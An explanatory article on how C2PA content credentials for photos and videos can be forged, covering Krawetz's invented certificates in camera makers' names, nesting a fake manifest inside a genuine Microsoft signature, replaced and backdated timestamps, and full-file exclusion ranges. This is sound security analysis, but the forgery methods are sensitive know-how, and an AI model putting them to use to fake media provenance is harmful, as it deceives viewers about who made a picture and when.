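# Neal Krawetz's demonstrations that C2PA content credentials can be forged

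## What a content credential records and what checking it shows

A content credential is a signed record that accompanies a picture, video or sound recording. It states where the file came from and how people or software have changed it since. An industry body, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), writes the specification for these records, which is also called C2PA. The white paper *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025) describes the body as a Linux Foundation project with over 300 participating organisations, institutions and individuals. The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) is a separate group, which Adobe founded in 2019 with The New York Times and Twitter and still leads. It promotes the standard, gives away open-source software for signing files, and runs the Verify website, where anyone can upload a file and see what its credential contains.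 Software that checks credentials, as the Verify website does, is called a validator.

Neal Krawetz is a forensic researcher who writes the Hacker Factor blog and founded FotoForensics, a service that analyses uploaded pictures for signs of alteration. From late 2023 he published files on the blog with false credentials that validators accepted. The software blogger Sean Goedecke names him as the apparent leader of the opposition to C2PA.

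Krawetz has a stake in the dispute. He sells a commercial version of FotoForensics, and in April 2024 he proposed his own signing scheme, VIDA, which he later replaced with SEAL (Secure Evidence Attribution Label). A SEAL signer publishes a public key in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and anyone who can look up that directory can check the signature, as the code page *SEAL C* explains. Melcher System's *Securing the Visual Record*, a guide to provenance methods, presents SEAL as a free alternative to C2PA, which relies on commercial certificate authorities. In the Hacker Factor post *SEAL Unbundled*, Krawetz announced changes to harden SEAL's software and specification. He also declined to join C2PA because he reads its membership terms as a ban on public disclosure. His stake doesn't make his demonstrations wrong, and a reader can check them by uploading one of his files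 and seeing what the validator displays. But it is a reason to consider the demonstrations separately from his harsh verdicts, such as "C2PA is the problem."

### Building a manifest for one photograph

Suppose a photographer takes a picture of a flooded bridge with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera produces a manifest, the block of data that holds the credential, and embeds it in the picture file.

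A manifest starts with assertions, each of which is a single statement, such as the camera model, the place, or the time on the camera's clock. C2PA lists 20 standard kinds and lets signers define others, but requires only two in every manifest. One records actions, in this case that the camera created the picture. The other is the hard binding, which ties the manifest to this particular file. Most of the standard kinds exist only in C2PA, but some carry information that older metadata formats can also store. Krawetz points out in his May 2024 slides, *Authenticity from the attacker's perspective*, that ordinary metadata already hold the camera model, date, location and photographer's name, and that anyone can rewrite them. C2PA adds a signature to such statements and a way to check it.

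The hard binding usually relies on a hash, a short number that software computes from the bytes of a file. The same bytes always give the same hash, changing one byte gives a very different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash as a given one. The camera stores the photograph's hash in the binding assertion. The hash leaves out the part of the file reserved for the manifest, called an exclusion range, because a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.

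Next the camera creates the claim, C, which lists the assertions with a hash of each one. It signs the claim with a private key, a secret number k that only the signer should hold: s = Sign(k, C). Anyone can use the matching public key to check that s is a valid signature for C, but not to sign a different claim. The assertions, claim and signature together make up the manifest.

A public key is only a number, so the file also needs a certificate to connect it to a name. A certificate is a signed statement by an issuer that the key belongs to, for example, a particular camera maker. The issuer has its own certificate from another issuer, and so on up to a root authority. In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* (July 2024), Krawetz compares this certificate chain to hiring a handyman recommended by a friend of a friend. The recommendations are useful only if they lead back to someone you already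 trust. For a validator, the equivalent of that person is an entry on its trust list, which contains the certificates and root authorities it accepts as known.

C2PA makes the last part, a trusted timestamp, optional because a camera in the field may have no connection. To get one, the camera, or software later on, sends a hash to an outside time authority such as DigiCert, which returns a signed statement that it saw that hash at a given moment. Krawetz, in *C2PA's Time Warp* (March 2024), likens the authority to a notary. The timestamp shows that the photograph existed by that moment, but not how much earlier it was made. Signers can add a timestamp afterwards if the certificate has not yet expired. Without one, the manifest becomes invalid when the certificate expires.

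### Checking the photograph, and altering it in two ways

Version 2.3 of the specification (C2PA, 2026) sets the order in which a validator checks these parts. The validator finds the most recent manifest and its claim, then checks the signature, the timestamp and whether the issuer has revoked the certificate (withdrawn it early, for instance because a key was stolen). Next it checks the assertions, then any earlier files that went into this one, and finally the content itself.

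C2PA defines three grades of result in its *Security Considerations*. A file is well-formed if software can parse it without syntax errors. It is valid if the signature also matches and the certificate is within its dates and unrevoked. It is trusted if the certificate chain also ends at an authority on the trust list. The timestamp matters most when a certificate later expires or is revoked, because the manifest can still be valid if the validator can confirm that it was signed before then.

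If someone changes one byte of the flooded bridge picture, the validator computes the hash of the altered picture and finds that it differs from the stored h. The forger could write the new hash into the binding assertion, but then the assertion would no longer match the hash recorded for it in the claim. The forger could correct the claim too, but the signature s would not match the new claim, and making a new signature requires the private key, which the forger does not have.

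Checking a credential also detects changes to the statements in the manifest. In *C2PA's Time Warp*, Krawetz notes that altering one digit of the recorded creation time of a picture from Microsoft's Bing Image Creator makes the signature fail. *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* describes a case that was not set up as a test. Someone had edited a Nikon-signed picture after it was signed, and the Verify website showed a large red warning and withheld the picture's metadata. Krawetz criticizes C2PA, but his examples show that this part of the design works as advertised.

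A failed check means that the file differs from the one that was signed. It proves little about why the file was changed or whether its meaning changed. Social media platforms routinely resize and recompress uploads, which changes the bytes without changing anything a viewer would notice, so a file that fails could be a forgery or a smaller copy of the original.

In the second alteration, the forger deletes the manifest, changes the picture as much as they like, and signs the result with their own key. The new manifest contains the hash of the altered picture, a claim that matches the new assertions, and a signature that matches the new claim, so every comparison the validator makes succeeds. The validator can't detect that the original manifest is missing, because nothing in the file refers to it. The result therefore depends on the new signer's certificate. If its chain doesn't lead to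 an authority on the trust list, the file is at best valid but not trusted, and a careful validator will report an unknown source. If the forger can get a listed company's software to sign the file, the validator will report it as trusted.

C2PA's *Security Considerations* states that the technology "does not offer any protection against the complete removal" of manifests. Removing one manifest from a series does leave a trace, as does moving a manifest to a different picture. As a partial remedy for complete removal, C2PA proposes keeping a copy of the manifest in an online store and finding it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a set of measurements that near-identical pictures share. Both methods are optional. Because fingerprints match only approximately, C2PA recommends that a person review the results of a fingerprint search.

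Krawetz concludes from gaps like this one that C2PA requires users to trust everything. He makes the claim in *C2PA's Time Warp*, in reply to a C2PA leader who had told him that "you have to trust something". The flooded bridge example suggests that he overstates the case. Someone who has the camera maker's genuine public key does not have to trust the agency, websites or strangers who passed the picture along, because none of them can alter it and keep the maker's signature valid. That person still has to trust the signer and needs a sound way of learning who the signer is.

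### Four questions behind the word "valid"

The two altered pictures could be identical to the last pixel, and yet one fails the check and the other passes. "Valid" therefore cannot mean simply that a picture is all right. A viewer who sees the word may take it as an answer to any of four questions:

- Who signed? The second forgery passes under a new signer, and it will mislead people if they do not look at the name, or if the name is itself invented.
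- Is the file intact? The check compares the file with its state at the moment of signing. For the second forgery, that moment came after the alteration.
- When was it signed? The time on the camera's clock is one more assertion. Only a trusted timestamp brings in an outside witness.
- Is what it says true? A signature shows that the holder of a key put it on a statement, whatever the statement was.

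C2PA claims to answer the first question, but in a narrow sense of "who". The trust model in its *Security Considerations* rests on the identity of the claim generator, the software or device that produced the claim. Until version 2.0 of the specification, from January 2024, the signer could also be a person or an organisation. Since then, a person's name can appear in a separate identity assertion, whose reliability depends on the identity system its creator chose. For the flooded bridge, the signature identifies the make of camera but not the photographer. C2PA also lists self-signed certificates that imitate real ones among the threats that validators must withstand. A self-signed certificate is one that its maker issued without any outside authority.

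C2PA's firmest claim is that a credential reveals changes to a file. It describes the hard binding as "ensuring that any changes to the asset will invalidate the Manifest". Krawetz disputes the word "any". In his slides, he says that the specification does not require the binding to cover the whole file and that users must take full coverage on trust.

According to C2PA, a trusted timestamp establishes that this exact file and its manifest existed at a given time. Without one, the only evidence of the time is the signer's own statement. Krawetz and C2PA are closer on this point than on others. He calls the outside authority's timestamp the only part of C2PA that seems trustworthy, but objects that the specification leaves it optional.

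C2PA does not claim to establish whether a picture shows what happened. According to the white paper, content credentials make no "value judgments about whether a given set of provenance data is 'true'", and C2PA adds that they are no cure-all for misinformation. Provenance is the history of a file, such as which camera took it, on what day, and which program cropped it. Authenticity, to most viewers, means that the picture shows what happened. A photographer who floods a model bridge in a studio can give the picture a flawless provenance, while an honest snapshot of a real flood may have no recorded provenance at all. C2PA does not vouch for the scene or for the recorded history. It aims to show that the record is well-formed, that nobody has tampered with it, and that its signer is on a known list. C2PA also describes a hardware attack in which someone feeds false image data to the camera's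 processor from behind the lens, causing a real camera to sign a picture it did not take.

A demonstration counts more against C2PA if it makes a false signer appear genuine or an altered file appear intact, because either result contradicts what C2PA promises. C2PA does not promise that the information a genuine signer signs is true, although viewers may well believe it does.

Krawetz's demonstrations appeared over about eight months. By 30 November 2023 he had described on his blog several ways to falsify credentials, including with certificates in other companies' names. In December he explained the self-signed version to the leaders of C2PA and CAI. *C2PA's Time Warp*, on unreliable dates, followed on 4 March 2024, and VIDA came in April. In May he presented his slides to the IPTC, the news industry's metadata standards body, with a live demonstration billed as a forgery in under one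 minute. *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, his long account of how certificate chains fail in C2PA, is dated 8 July 2024.

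## Who signed: invented certificates and the trust list

Free software can create a certificate with any name the user types, so anyone can make one for "Leica Camera AG" within minutes. If the certificate is self-signed, the issuer's signature will still pass a validator's check, because the forger made that signature too.

A longer certificate chain doesn't help, because a forger can generate the key for every certificate in it, including the root, and all the signatures will be correct. But the forger can't issue certificates under a root on the validator's trust list without that root's private key. So only a match with the trust list is evidence of who holds the signing key. Even a match shows only that a listed authority, or someone that authority vouched for, was satisfied that the name was correct.

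Researchers use the same property to make test files. Nemecek, He and colleagues (2026) signed all their images for *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* with a certificate chain they made themselves, because this produces a cryptographically valid manifest without any outside authority.

### The forgeries of late 2023

Krawetz's early forgeries used self-signed certificates in other companies' names. Hackaday, a website for electronics hobbyists, tried the same with Leica's name in an article of 30 November 2023, which Krawetz links to in his slides. Leica had just released the M11-P, the first camera to put content credentials in every photograph. Hackaday's writer took a picture with a Game Boy Camera, a toy accessory from the 1990s, added metadata from a real M11-P photograph, and signed it with a self-made certificate for "Leica Camera AG". CAI's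 signing tool rejected several attempts before accepting one. The Verify website then listed the picture as taken with a Leica camera and signed by Leica Camera AG, and displayed Leica's red logo.

Krawetz suspected that Verify only looked for the word "Leica" in the certificate. Comparing the forged certificate's public key with Leica's real one would have exposed the fake. Some readers commented that this was a fault in the validator, not the standard. They were right about that, but the fault was serious because the logo apparently came from the website and not from the file, which gave viewers reason to think that CAI had recognised the camera.

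### From a warning label to an official list

According to *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates*, Krawetz's explanation to the leaders of C2PA and CAI in December 2023 led them to change Verify, which began to label self-signed certificates as coming from an "unknown source". His post is the only public account of that exchange. It also quotes a message that CAI sent to developers on its Discord server on 19 December 2023, saying that Verify now had a "known certificate" list "to prevent self-signed certs etc from imitating known entities like Leica". The mention of Leica suggests that the Hackaday article was at least part of the reason for the list. C2PA has since confirmed the list's purpose on its website, crediting the list with "preventing unknown signers from appearing as valid", but it does not mention who prompted the change.

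With the list in place, a Verify user who uploaded the Game Boy picture should have seen a warning. Developers of other validators could not offer the same protection until CAI published the list on 28 May 2024, again on Discord. It contained root certificates for Microsoft, Leica, Adobe and Truepic (which supplies signing technology to other companies), and individual certificates for nine more companies. Companies could ask to join by e-mail, but Krawetz could find no criteria for admission. He saw a handful of developers ask on Discord, but saw none of them added. His criticism that outsiders could not reproduce Verify's results about which signers were known for five months seems fair, whatever one thinks of the alternative he proposes.

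The Content Authenticity Initiative (CAI) had said that C2PA would provide guidance in early 2024. Version 2.0 of the specification introduced a C2PA trust list in January 2024, but C2PA acknowledges in its white paper that the list was "internally maintained & unofficial" until a conformance program took it over. CAI's *Raising the bar for trust* dates the program's soft launch to a New York summit in June 2025.

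C2PA's conformance program covers software and devices that sign files, validators, and the authorities that issue certificates. Applicants sign a legal agreement with C2PA and submit diagrams and documentation, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*. The maker of a signing product must also describe how the product generates and stores its keys. If C2PA accepts the product, an authority on C2PA's trust list can issue it a certificate, which records one of two assurance levels. The higher level means more confidence that the product signs only what its maker intended. The certificate authority SSL.com announced in September 2025 that it had joined the list (*SSL.com Joins the C2PA Trust List as a Conformant CA*, 2025), and DigiCert (2025) had joined by November.

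C2PA froze the older list, by then called the interim trust list, on 1 January 2026. It takes no new entries, but the certificates already on it work until they expire, and validators that use the list will keep accepting anything signed with them before then. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists* says only that Verify will move to the official list "at some point", and in October 2026 C2PA's *FAQs* still named Verify as a tool that uses the interim one. If that description is accurate, the best-known validator checks signers against a list that C2PA itself treats as legacy. A camera certified this year by an authority that appears only on the official list would get the same warning as an invented certificate.

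Sources disagree about how much a place on the official list proves. C2PA writes that products must meet "stringent technical and security requirements". But according to Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), which summarises a May 2025 talk on the program, applicants would at first assert their own compliance, because audits are complex and C2PA wanted to launch quickly. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) is a summary for policymakers by Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, a team mostly from the University of Maryland, Baltimore County. It reports that certification rests largely on what companies say about themselves, and that nobody examines a product's source code or tests how it behaves. The abstract of the team's full study adds that the program lacks defined requirements.

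The study examined version 0.1 of the program, so part of its criticism may be out of date. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) reports that the program has defined and enforced security levels for signing certificates since version 2.3 of the specification. The criticism of validators still seems to apply, because they had no security requirements as of April 2026, according to that month's summary.

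To establish who signed, though, the program mainly has to stop a stranger from obtaining a certificate in Nikon's name, which is easier than certifying that a product is secure. A legal agreement and an application that staff read probably keep impostors out fairly well, even if they reveal little about the quality of the applicant's code.

### A genuine signature around a false one

By July 2024 Krawetz had a way around Verify's "unknown source" warning. He had made his own root certificate and used it to issue certificates in the names of Adobe, Microsoft and Nikon. He used these to sign AI-generated pictures of clowns. Verify showed the false names but added the warning in a gray box, which he considered easy to overlook. He then uploaded the "Nikon" picture to Microsoft Designer, an online design tool, and downloaded it without making any changes. Designer added Microsoft's own signature.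 Verify then reported a picture from Microsoft with one dependency from Nikon, and no longer showed the warning.

This works because C2PA allows a file to carry its history in layers. When a program edits a picture that already has a manifest, it can keep the old manifest, record the earlier picture as an "ingredient" in a new one, and sign the new one. Microsoft's signature on the clown picture was therefore genuine, but it showed only that Microsoft's service had produced this file from an earlier one that came with this manifest, not that Nikon took the picture. However, Verify displayed Nikon's name under a signer it recognised, without indicating that it did not recognise the signer of the earlier manifest.

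Krawetz infers that Verify checked whether the inner chain was complete but not whether its root was on the trust list. He had included his own root in the file, so the chain was complete, and every signature in it was correct. CAI's command-line program, c2patool, extracted only the outer chain, so he had to build his own tool to examine the inner one.

Designer could have rejected the picture or recorded that its signer was unknown. Verify's failure to flag the "Nikon" manifest as an ingredient is harder to excuse, since it had flagged the same manifest on its own. C2PA warns that a validator can't always verify an ingredient fully, because some of the ingredient's data may be missing. For example, software can't recompute the original picture's hash without the picture. But the certificate chain was in the file, so Verify could have checked it against its trust list.

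The post opens with a more disturbing example, an AI-generated picture presented as a news photograph of the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. Krawetz wrote the accompanying story, but someone else made the forgery, and he did not have permission to name that person. Verify showed no warning and no sign of AI involvement, and it reported that the picture used an Adobe Stock photograph by "鄧小平", or Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader at the time of the protests. Krawetz presents the "Nikon" picture as a demonstration of how this one was made. Again the outer signature really was Microsoft's, so the record correctly identified the last signer, but it was false about the picture's earlier history, which a provenance record is meant to document.

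It is unclear whether validators still behave this way, as nobody appears to have published a retest of either file. Version 2.3 of the specification has a separate stage for validating ingredients, and according to the documentation of *c2pa 0.85.2*, CAI's current software library grades a file's manifests on trust as well as on structure and cryptography. Neither fact establishes what Verify now displays when a manifest from a listed signer includes an ingredient signed by an unlisted one. The command-line tool, *c2patool 0.26.68*, leaves users to set up checks against a list of known certificates through a separate subcommand.

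There is better evidence that validators disagree with one another. In spring 2026 Golaszewski and colleagues gave two certified validators the same AI-generated image, which carried a signature from a real Nikon camera. Adobe's validator reported the signature as valid, and the other, Verifieddit, reported it as invalid. The certificate in this case was revoked, not invented, but the result shows that certified validators can still give users conflicting answers.

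### Whose list should count?

Krawetz would rather have C2PA use the Common CA Database (CCADB), which browser makers, including Mozilla, Microsoft and Google, run to record the certificate authorities they accept. A browser shows a warning when a website's certificate chain does not end at one of these authorities. The authorities undergo audits and follow strict rules for vetting applicants. Krawetz argues that nobody should trust a C2PA signature unless its chain also ends at one of them.

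Almost everything fails that test. FotoForensics had received over 2,500 pictures with C2PA signatures by July 2024, and Krawetz found only one whose certificate chain led to a CCADB authority. It was the Nikon-signed picture that someone had edited after signing.

The count shows that C2PA signers hardly ever used the web's certificate authorities, but it isn't evidence that any of the 2,500 signers was false. Many of the pictures came from services such as OpenAI's and Adobe's, and those companies most likely did sign them, under roots that browsers had no reason to include. The one exception shows that a good chain alone doesn't prove a picture is authentic. Its chain led to a recognised authority, but the picture was not the one that Nikon's certificate had signed.

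His comparison with Truepic is a better argument. Truepic also created its own root and used it to issue certificates to the BBC, OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face. That chain has the same form as the one behind his clowns. Truepic presumably had its customers' permission, but no calculation on the file can confirm that. The only technical difference is that CAI had put Truepic's root on its list. Until the list was published in May 2024, an outsider with both files therefore had no independent way to tell the authorised chain from the invented one. After that, the remaining disagreement was about who should run the list.

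The main objection to using CCADB is that its authorities vet applicants for other purposes. The CA/Browser Forum's *Latest Baseline Requirements*, in the version of 3 December 2026, govern TLS server certificates, which websites use to prove their domain names. Confirming who controls a camera maker's domain does not show whether its cameras keep their keys safe. Lists for special purposes are also common. The PKI Consortium's *List of Trust Lists* distinguishes certificates for websites, e-mail and software, and includes a separate repository for checking electronic passports. C2PA cites Adobe's and the European Union's trust lists as precedents, alongside the browsers' lists. Krawetz's version of the web's list itself combined Mozilla's authorities for websites and e-mail with Microsoft's for software.

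Krawetz accepts private roots for closed groups, such as the staff of NASA or the City of York, but he objects that C2PA asks the general public to rely on a list that a few interested companies control. The conformance program only partly addresses this objection. The admission rules are now public and independent certificate authorities issue the certificates, but C2PA still decides who gets in. The web's certificate system has had failures too. In 2011, a genuine authority issued fraudulent certificates for Google, Microsoft, Yahoo and Skype.

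Recent measurements suggest that neither list separates real signers from doubtful ones very well. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) bought 605 clips from 19 commercial video models and examined the clips' credentials in *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs*. They wrote their own rules for each vendor. For BytePlus, which sells the Seedance models, they specified in advance which root the certificate chain must end at and which company the certificate must name.

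| Product | Where the certificate chain ends | Result under the researchers' rules |
|---|---|---|
| Seedance, three models (BytePlus) | An e-mail root on Mozilla's list but not on C2PA's | All 187 clips passed |
| FLUX.3 (Black Forest Labs) | The same e-mail root | The single clip passed |
| Gen-4.5 (Runway) | A root on C2PA's list | The single clip failed, with an invalid signing credential |
| Grok Imagine (xAI) | A new self-made root for each clip | None of the 142 clips passed |

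Krawetz's rule would accept the roots behind Seedance and FLUX.3, which are not on C2PA's list. Runway's clip failed even though C2PA recognises its root, but one clip is too few to say much about Runway. The Grok clips are the hardest case for identifying a signer from the file. There is no reason to doubt that xAI's service made them, but each carries a throwaway certificate marked "LOCAL USE ONLY", and a stranger could make an equally convincing one. In a small test, Mei and colleagues built three forged chains, and their verifier rejected all three by checking them against a root chosen in advance.

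Christian Paquin, a member of C2PA's Technical Working Group, defended the standard in June 2025, writing that attackers "can't successfully impersonate another party cryptographically", although their fakes may mislead people as lookalike web addresses do. He is right about the cryptography, since none of these forgers obtained the private key of Leica, Nikon or Adobe. But they didn't need those keys, and the comparison with web addresses understates the problem. A lookalike address must differ from the real one by at least one character, because no two sites can share a name, whereas Hackaday's certificate used the exact name "Leica Camera AG". Viewers therefore can't detect an invented certificate by reading the name carefully, as they could with a misspelled address, and must rely on software that checks it against a good trust list.

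C2PA goes further than Paquin and tells the public that faking content credentials "would require breaking current cryptographic standards". That is true of signing with someone else's key. But most readers will take it to mean that a credential bearing Nikon's name must come from Nikon, and Krawetz's clown picture is a counterexample.

In *Trust List Information*, Paquin proposes letting a signer outside C2PA's list add a pointer to another list that includes it, such as the IPTC's register of verified news publishers. Viewers could then see more than "unknown" when the signer is a small newspaper, for example. A forger could add the same pointer, so a validator would still have to fetch the register and check the signer's certificate against it before showing the newspaper's name.

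## Whether the file is intact and when it was signed

The signature in a content credential protects the file, so changing the picture makes the signature invalid. The signing software also sends a hash of the signature to a time authority, which returns a signed statement of the time. This statement is the trusted timestamp, and it becomes invalid if the signature is changed.

However, the signer finished s before T existed, so nothing in the signed data refers to T. Anyone who later has the file can delete T, send the same hash to a time authority again, and insert the new statement T′ with its later time t′. Golaszewski and colleagues demonstrated this by replacing a picture's timestamp, and CAI's Verify website displayed the new date without indicating that it might not be the original.

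An honest timestamp authority stamps only the current time, so replacing a timestamp can make a signature look newer but never older. The new timestamp is accurate, because the signature did exist by the time it gives, but it misleads people who take that time for the date of signing. That could lose a photographer a dispute about who had a picture first. Deleting the original timestamp may do more harm. Without it, the manifest becomes invalid when the signer's certificate expires, so a vandal can make a genuine picture fail validation by removing the timestamp.

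### Wrong clocks

For *C2PA's Time Warp* (March 2024), Krawetz compared the dates inside pictures that members of the public had uploaded to FotoForensics, rather than forging any himself.

According to Microsoft's entry, Bing Image Creator made one of these pictures at 19:34:25 GMT on 28 January 2024. DigiCert's timestamp was 19:34:24, a second before the recorded creation time. Krawetz saw the same error in most pictures from Microsoft. The intact signature ruled out a later edit, and he trusted DigiCert's clock, so he guessed that Microsoft's was running almost a second fast. Comparing the two dates exposed the error only because the clock was fast. A slow clock, or one set back on purpose, gives a date before the timestamp, just as a correct clock does.

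Pictures signed by Adobe's software had larger gaps. DigiCert timestamped a picture of a red car at 18:32:53 GMT on 13 December 2023. Its metadata include a Photoshop edit 19 seconds later and a Lightroom edit at 03:32:15 the next morning, yet Verify reported no problem. The gap in other pictures was 48 seconds, over a minute, or three hours. Krawetz mentions gaps of days in files he could not publish, including fake identity cards and medical records.

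Krawetz offers two explanations for the car picture. Either the metadata already contained impossible dates when Adobe's software signed them, or someone altered the file later and replaced the signatures. The first seems sufficient, so the picture is weak evidence of tampering, though it is good evidence that Adobe's software signs whatever dates it finds. A computer clock running a little fast would account for the 19 seconds. The Lightroom entry is suspiciously close to nine hours late, and nine hours is the difference between GMT and Japanese or Korean time. Subtracting exactly nine hours puts the entry 38 seconds before DigiCert's stamp, so a program may have mishandled the time zone.

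Krawetz also suspects that organised criminals are already exploiting the weakness. The fake identity cards suggest that forgers' files carry C2PA signatures. But a date later than the timestamp helps an investigator, so a competent forger would avoid it.

Verify and CAI's command-line tool, c2patool, made these comparisons harder than necessary by displaying DigiCert's time beside Microsoft's name without mentioning DigiCert. Users could not tell that the date came from a third party.

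### Altered timestamps and backdated signatures

In March 2024 Krawetz still regarded DigiCert's timestamp as the one trustworthy part of C2PA. But his May 2024 post *C2PA from the Attacker's Perspective* includes a timestamp that he altered without invalidating the credential. The post accompanied the IPTC panel at which he gave his live forgery demonstration.

In *C2PA and Untrusted Certificates* he calls this the "unverified timestamp problem" and suggests that Adobe's developers had tested too little and misunderstood timestamp certificates. If so, the software was reading the date from T without properly checking the authority's signature on it. A forger could then write in any date, including an earlier one, which isn't possible when replacing the timestamp with a genuine one. Developers who wanted to check the signature themselves had to find DigiCert's timestamp certificate on the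 company's website, because the list of known certificates that CAI published that May did not include it.

C2PA released version 2.1 of the specification in September 2024. C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026) says in its version history that, in this release, "All publicly disclosed security vulnerabilities have been addressed." Version 2.1 added detailed rules for validating timestamps and a separate trust list for time authorities. A validator that follows these rules should detect an edited date, because the authority's signature no longer matches. The rules don't prevent someone from replacing the timestamp, because the replacement, T′, can be a genuine statement from a listed authority. Golaszewski and colleagues report this weakness in versions 2.2 to 2.4.

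The proposed fix is to put the timestamped evidence in an assertion, which the signature then covers, so replacing the evidence would invalidate the signature. But the signer must reach the timestamp authority before signing, and a camera in the field often can't.

With backdating, the date is false from the start. Krawetz described a simple form in *Save The Date* (February 2024). The holder of an expired certificate can set a computer's clock back and sign a file, and the signature will appear to date from when the certificate was valid. Adobe's signing certificate had expired on 1 February 2024, and FotoForensics held over a hundred files with C2PA metadata that relied on it. Verify did not show the expiry. Someone who first received such a file in March could not tell a signature made in January from a backdated one unless the file had a trusted timestamp. An outside authority takes the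 time for that timestamp from its own clock, so setting back the signer's clock does not affect it.

C2PA's current rule on expired certificates closes this route, but it also invalidates authentic files. Golaszewski and colleagues describe a picture from a C2PA pilot run by Arizona's Secretary of State that passed validation in January 2025 but failed a year later in both Verify and Adobe's Inspect tool, although the file had not changed. They blame such failures partly on expired certificates, and note that US law requires officials to keep election records for 22 months. An archive that relies on credentials would have to treat the Arizona picture as unverified, even though it is not a forgery.

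### Bytes outside the hash

The hash has to skip the manifest, but C2PA also lets signers exclude other parts of the file. Version 2.2 (May 2025) allowed the ordinary file hash to leave out "classic metadata sections", where cameras have long stored dates and locations. Version 2.3 added exclusion ranges to a second method, which hashes a file section by section.

A C2PA hash can skip parts of a file, called exclusion ranges, to protect privacy. A photographer may want to publish a picture without revealing where they live or whom they visited, but deleting the GPS position makes the credential fail if the hash covers it. If the position lies in an exclusion range, the photographer can delete it and keep the signature valid, but anyone else can also change it without invalidating the signature.

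Google's Pixel 10 Pro, which C2PA has certified, stores its GPS data in such a range. Golaszewski and colleagues changed the location in a picture taken with one. Proofmode Verify, a certified validator, did not detect the change and displayed the false position. The same edit could place the flooded bridge in another country without changing any pixel or signed byte.

C2PA already includes a better model. A later claim can redact certain assertions, which means removing them openly, but nobody may modify an assertion once it is part of a claim. If Google had put the location in a redactable assertion, photographers could have removed it without forgers being able to rewrite it. The team suggests something similar, with additional signatures to record the redaction. The validator is also partly to blame in the Pixel case, because it could have left out the location or labelled it as unsigned.

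### The 2026 study

The timestamp and GPS examples come from the largest published examination of C2PA's security, which Golaszewski and colleagues posted in April 2026 and revised in June. They analysed version 2.2 of the specification, a selection of validators and an early version of the conformance program, and considered how C2PA works with the internet's standard timestamp protocol.

They also carried out what they describe as the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols, using a program called the Cryptographic Protocol Shapes Analyzer (CPSA). Given a description of a protocol's messages and what one party has observed, CPSA works out the essentially different histories that could have led to that observation, including those in which an attacker interfered. CPSA treats the cryptography as unbreakable, so any attack it finds comes from how the protocol's parts are combined. The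 analysis showed that a validator can hold a valid signature with a valid timestamp that differs from the one the signing software attached.

The team judged C2PA against five security goals. It attributes two to the specification and argues that any such system also needs the other three.

| Goal | Whose goal | Main evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim integrity: validators detect tampering with the credential | C2PA's | Validators accept revoked certificates |
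| Weak file integrity: validators detect changes outside the exclusion range | C2PA's | Validators accept revoked certificates |
| Timestamp agreement: signer and validator have the same timestamp | The team's | The replaced timestamp |
| Validator consistency: certified validators with the same rules and lists agree | The team's | Adobe's validator and Verifieddit disagreed about one picture |
| Strong file integrity: validators detect a change to any part of the file | The team's | The Pixel 10 Pro's altered location |

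Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA achieves none of the five goals. For the first two, that conclusion depends mostly on revocation, since a forger with a stolen key can sign anything if validators don't check whether the key has been revoked. Neither a replaced timestamp nor a false location in an exclusion range violates either of these two goals. Someone who thinks C2PA should be judged only by what it promises could therefore accept both demonstrations and still reject part of the conclusion.

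That defence is weaker when judged by C2PA's public statements than by the team's careful version of its goals. The Pixel picture clearly contradicts the promise that "any changes" to a file invalidate the manifest.

The team describes its analysis as independent. It is independent of C2PA but not of Krawetz, who is the second of the 11 authors. Another author, Edward Zieglar, works at the US National Security Agency. Krawetz's blog and slides had already raised the problems of altered timestamps, incomplete coverage of the file and validators that disagree. The study is best read as an extension of that work that adds a formal analysis, rather than as an independent replication. Its examples are still easier to check than most research findings, because they consist of files and the results that public validators give for them.

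Golaszewski and colleagues write that Google adopted some of their suggestions in the Pixel 10 Pro and C2PA adopted some in version 2.3 of its specification. One that C2PA adopted is probably the optional field in which signing software can declare which version of the specification it followed, because the team had blamed contradictory results partly on the missing version number. The team says version 2.4, released in April 2026, addresses none of their remaining concerns.

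### Winning numbers before the draw

In October 2026, David Buchanan published a more striking forgery that used the exclusion range. *How to Hack Time, With C2PA* (Buchanan, 2026) shows a EuroMillions ticket with the winning numbers for 28 August and a trusted timestamp from several hours before the draw. Buchanan had photographed a ticket that day, signed the picture and obtained the timestamp. After the draw, he edited the winning numbers into the picture, deliberately badly so that nobody would mistake it for an attempt at fraud. Verify accepted the edited picture, and he found no validator that flagged anything unusual.

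The time authority correctly attested that it had received a hash of Buchanan's signature before the draw, and the signature was valid. But Buchanan had set the exclusion range in the binding assertion to cover the entire file, all 3,995,383 bytes. The validator skipped the excluded bytes and hashed an empty input, which always produces the same value. That value matched the one stored in the assertion, and would have matched whatever numbers were on the ticket.

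Buchanan backdated the picture by attaching new content to an old signature, without replacing or altering the timestamp or relying on a wrong clock. A timestamp ordinarily shows that a file existed by a certain time, but this one shows only that a signature over an empty hash existed by then.

Buchanan credits Krawetz, whose *The Big Bulleted List* (June 2025) had named large exclusion ranges as a flaw. The Pixel example requires an honest signer who leaves something useful unprotected, whereas in Buchanan's version the forger signs the file and chooses the range. A forger cannot widen the range in somebody else's picture, because the signature covers the assertion that records the range, so he needs a signature of his own that validators accept. Buchanan had shown in an earlier post that he could get such a signature from Google's Pixel camera app for claims he chose.

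Google has moved away from outside time authorities on the Pixel 10, where the phone supplies its own trusted time. This works without a connection, but no outside party confirms the date. Buchanan is "highly sceptical" of the method, though he has not tested it. Tim Bray (2025), a software developer, noted in slides for an IPTC conference that a Pixel 10 picture's timestamp was "untrusted". That may mean only that the validator did not have Google's authority on its list, and it isn't evidence that the time was wrong.

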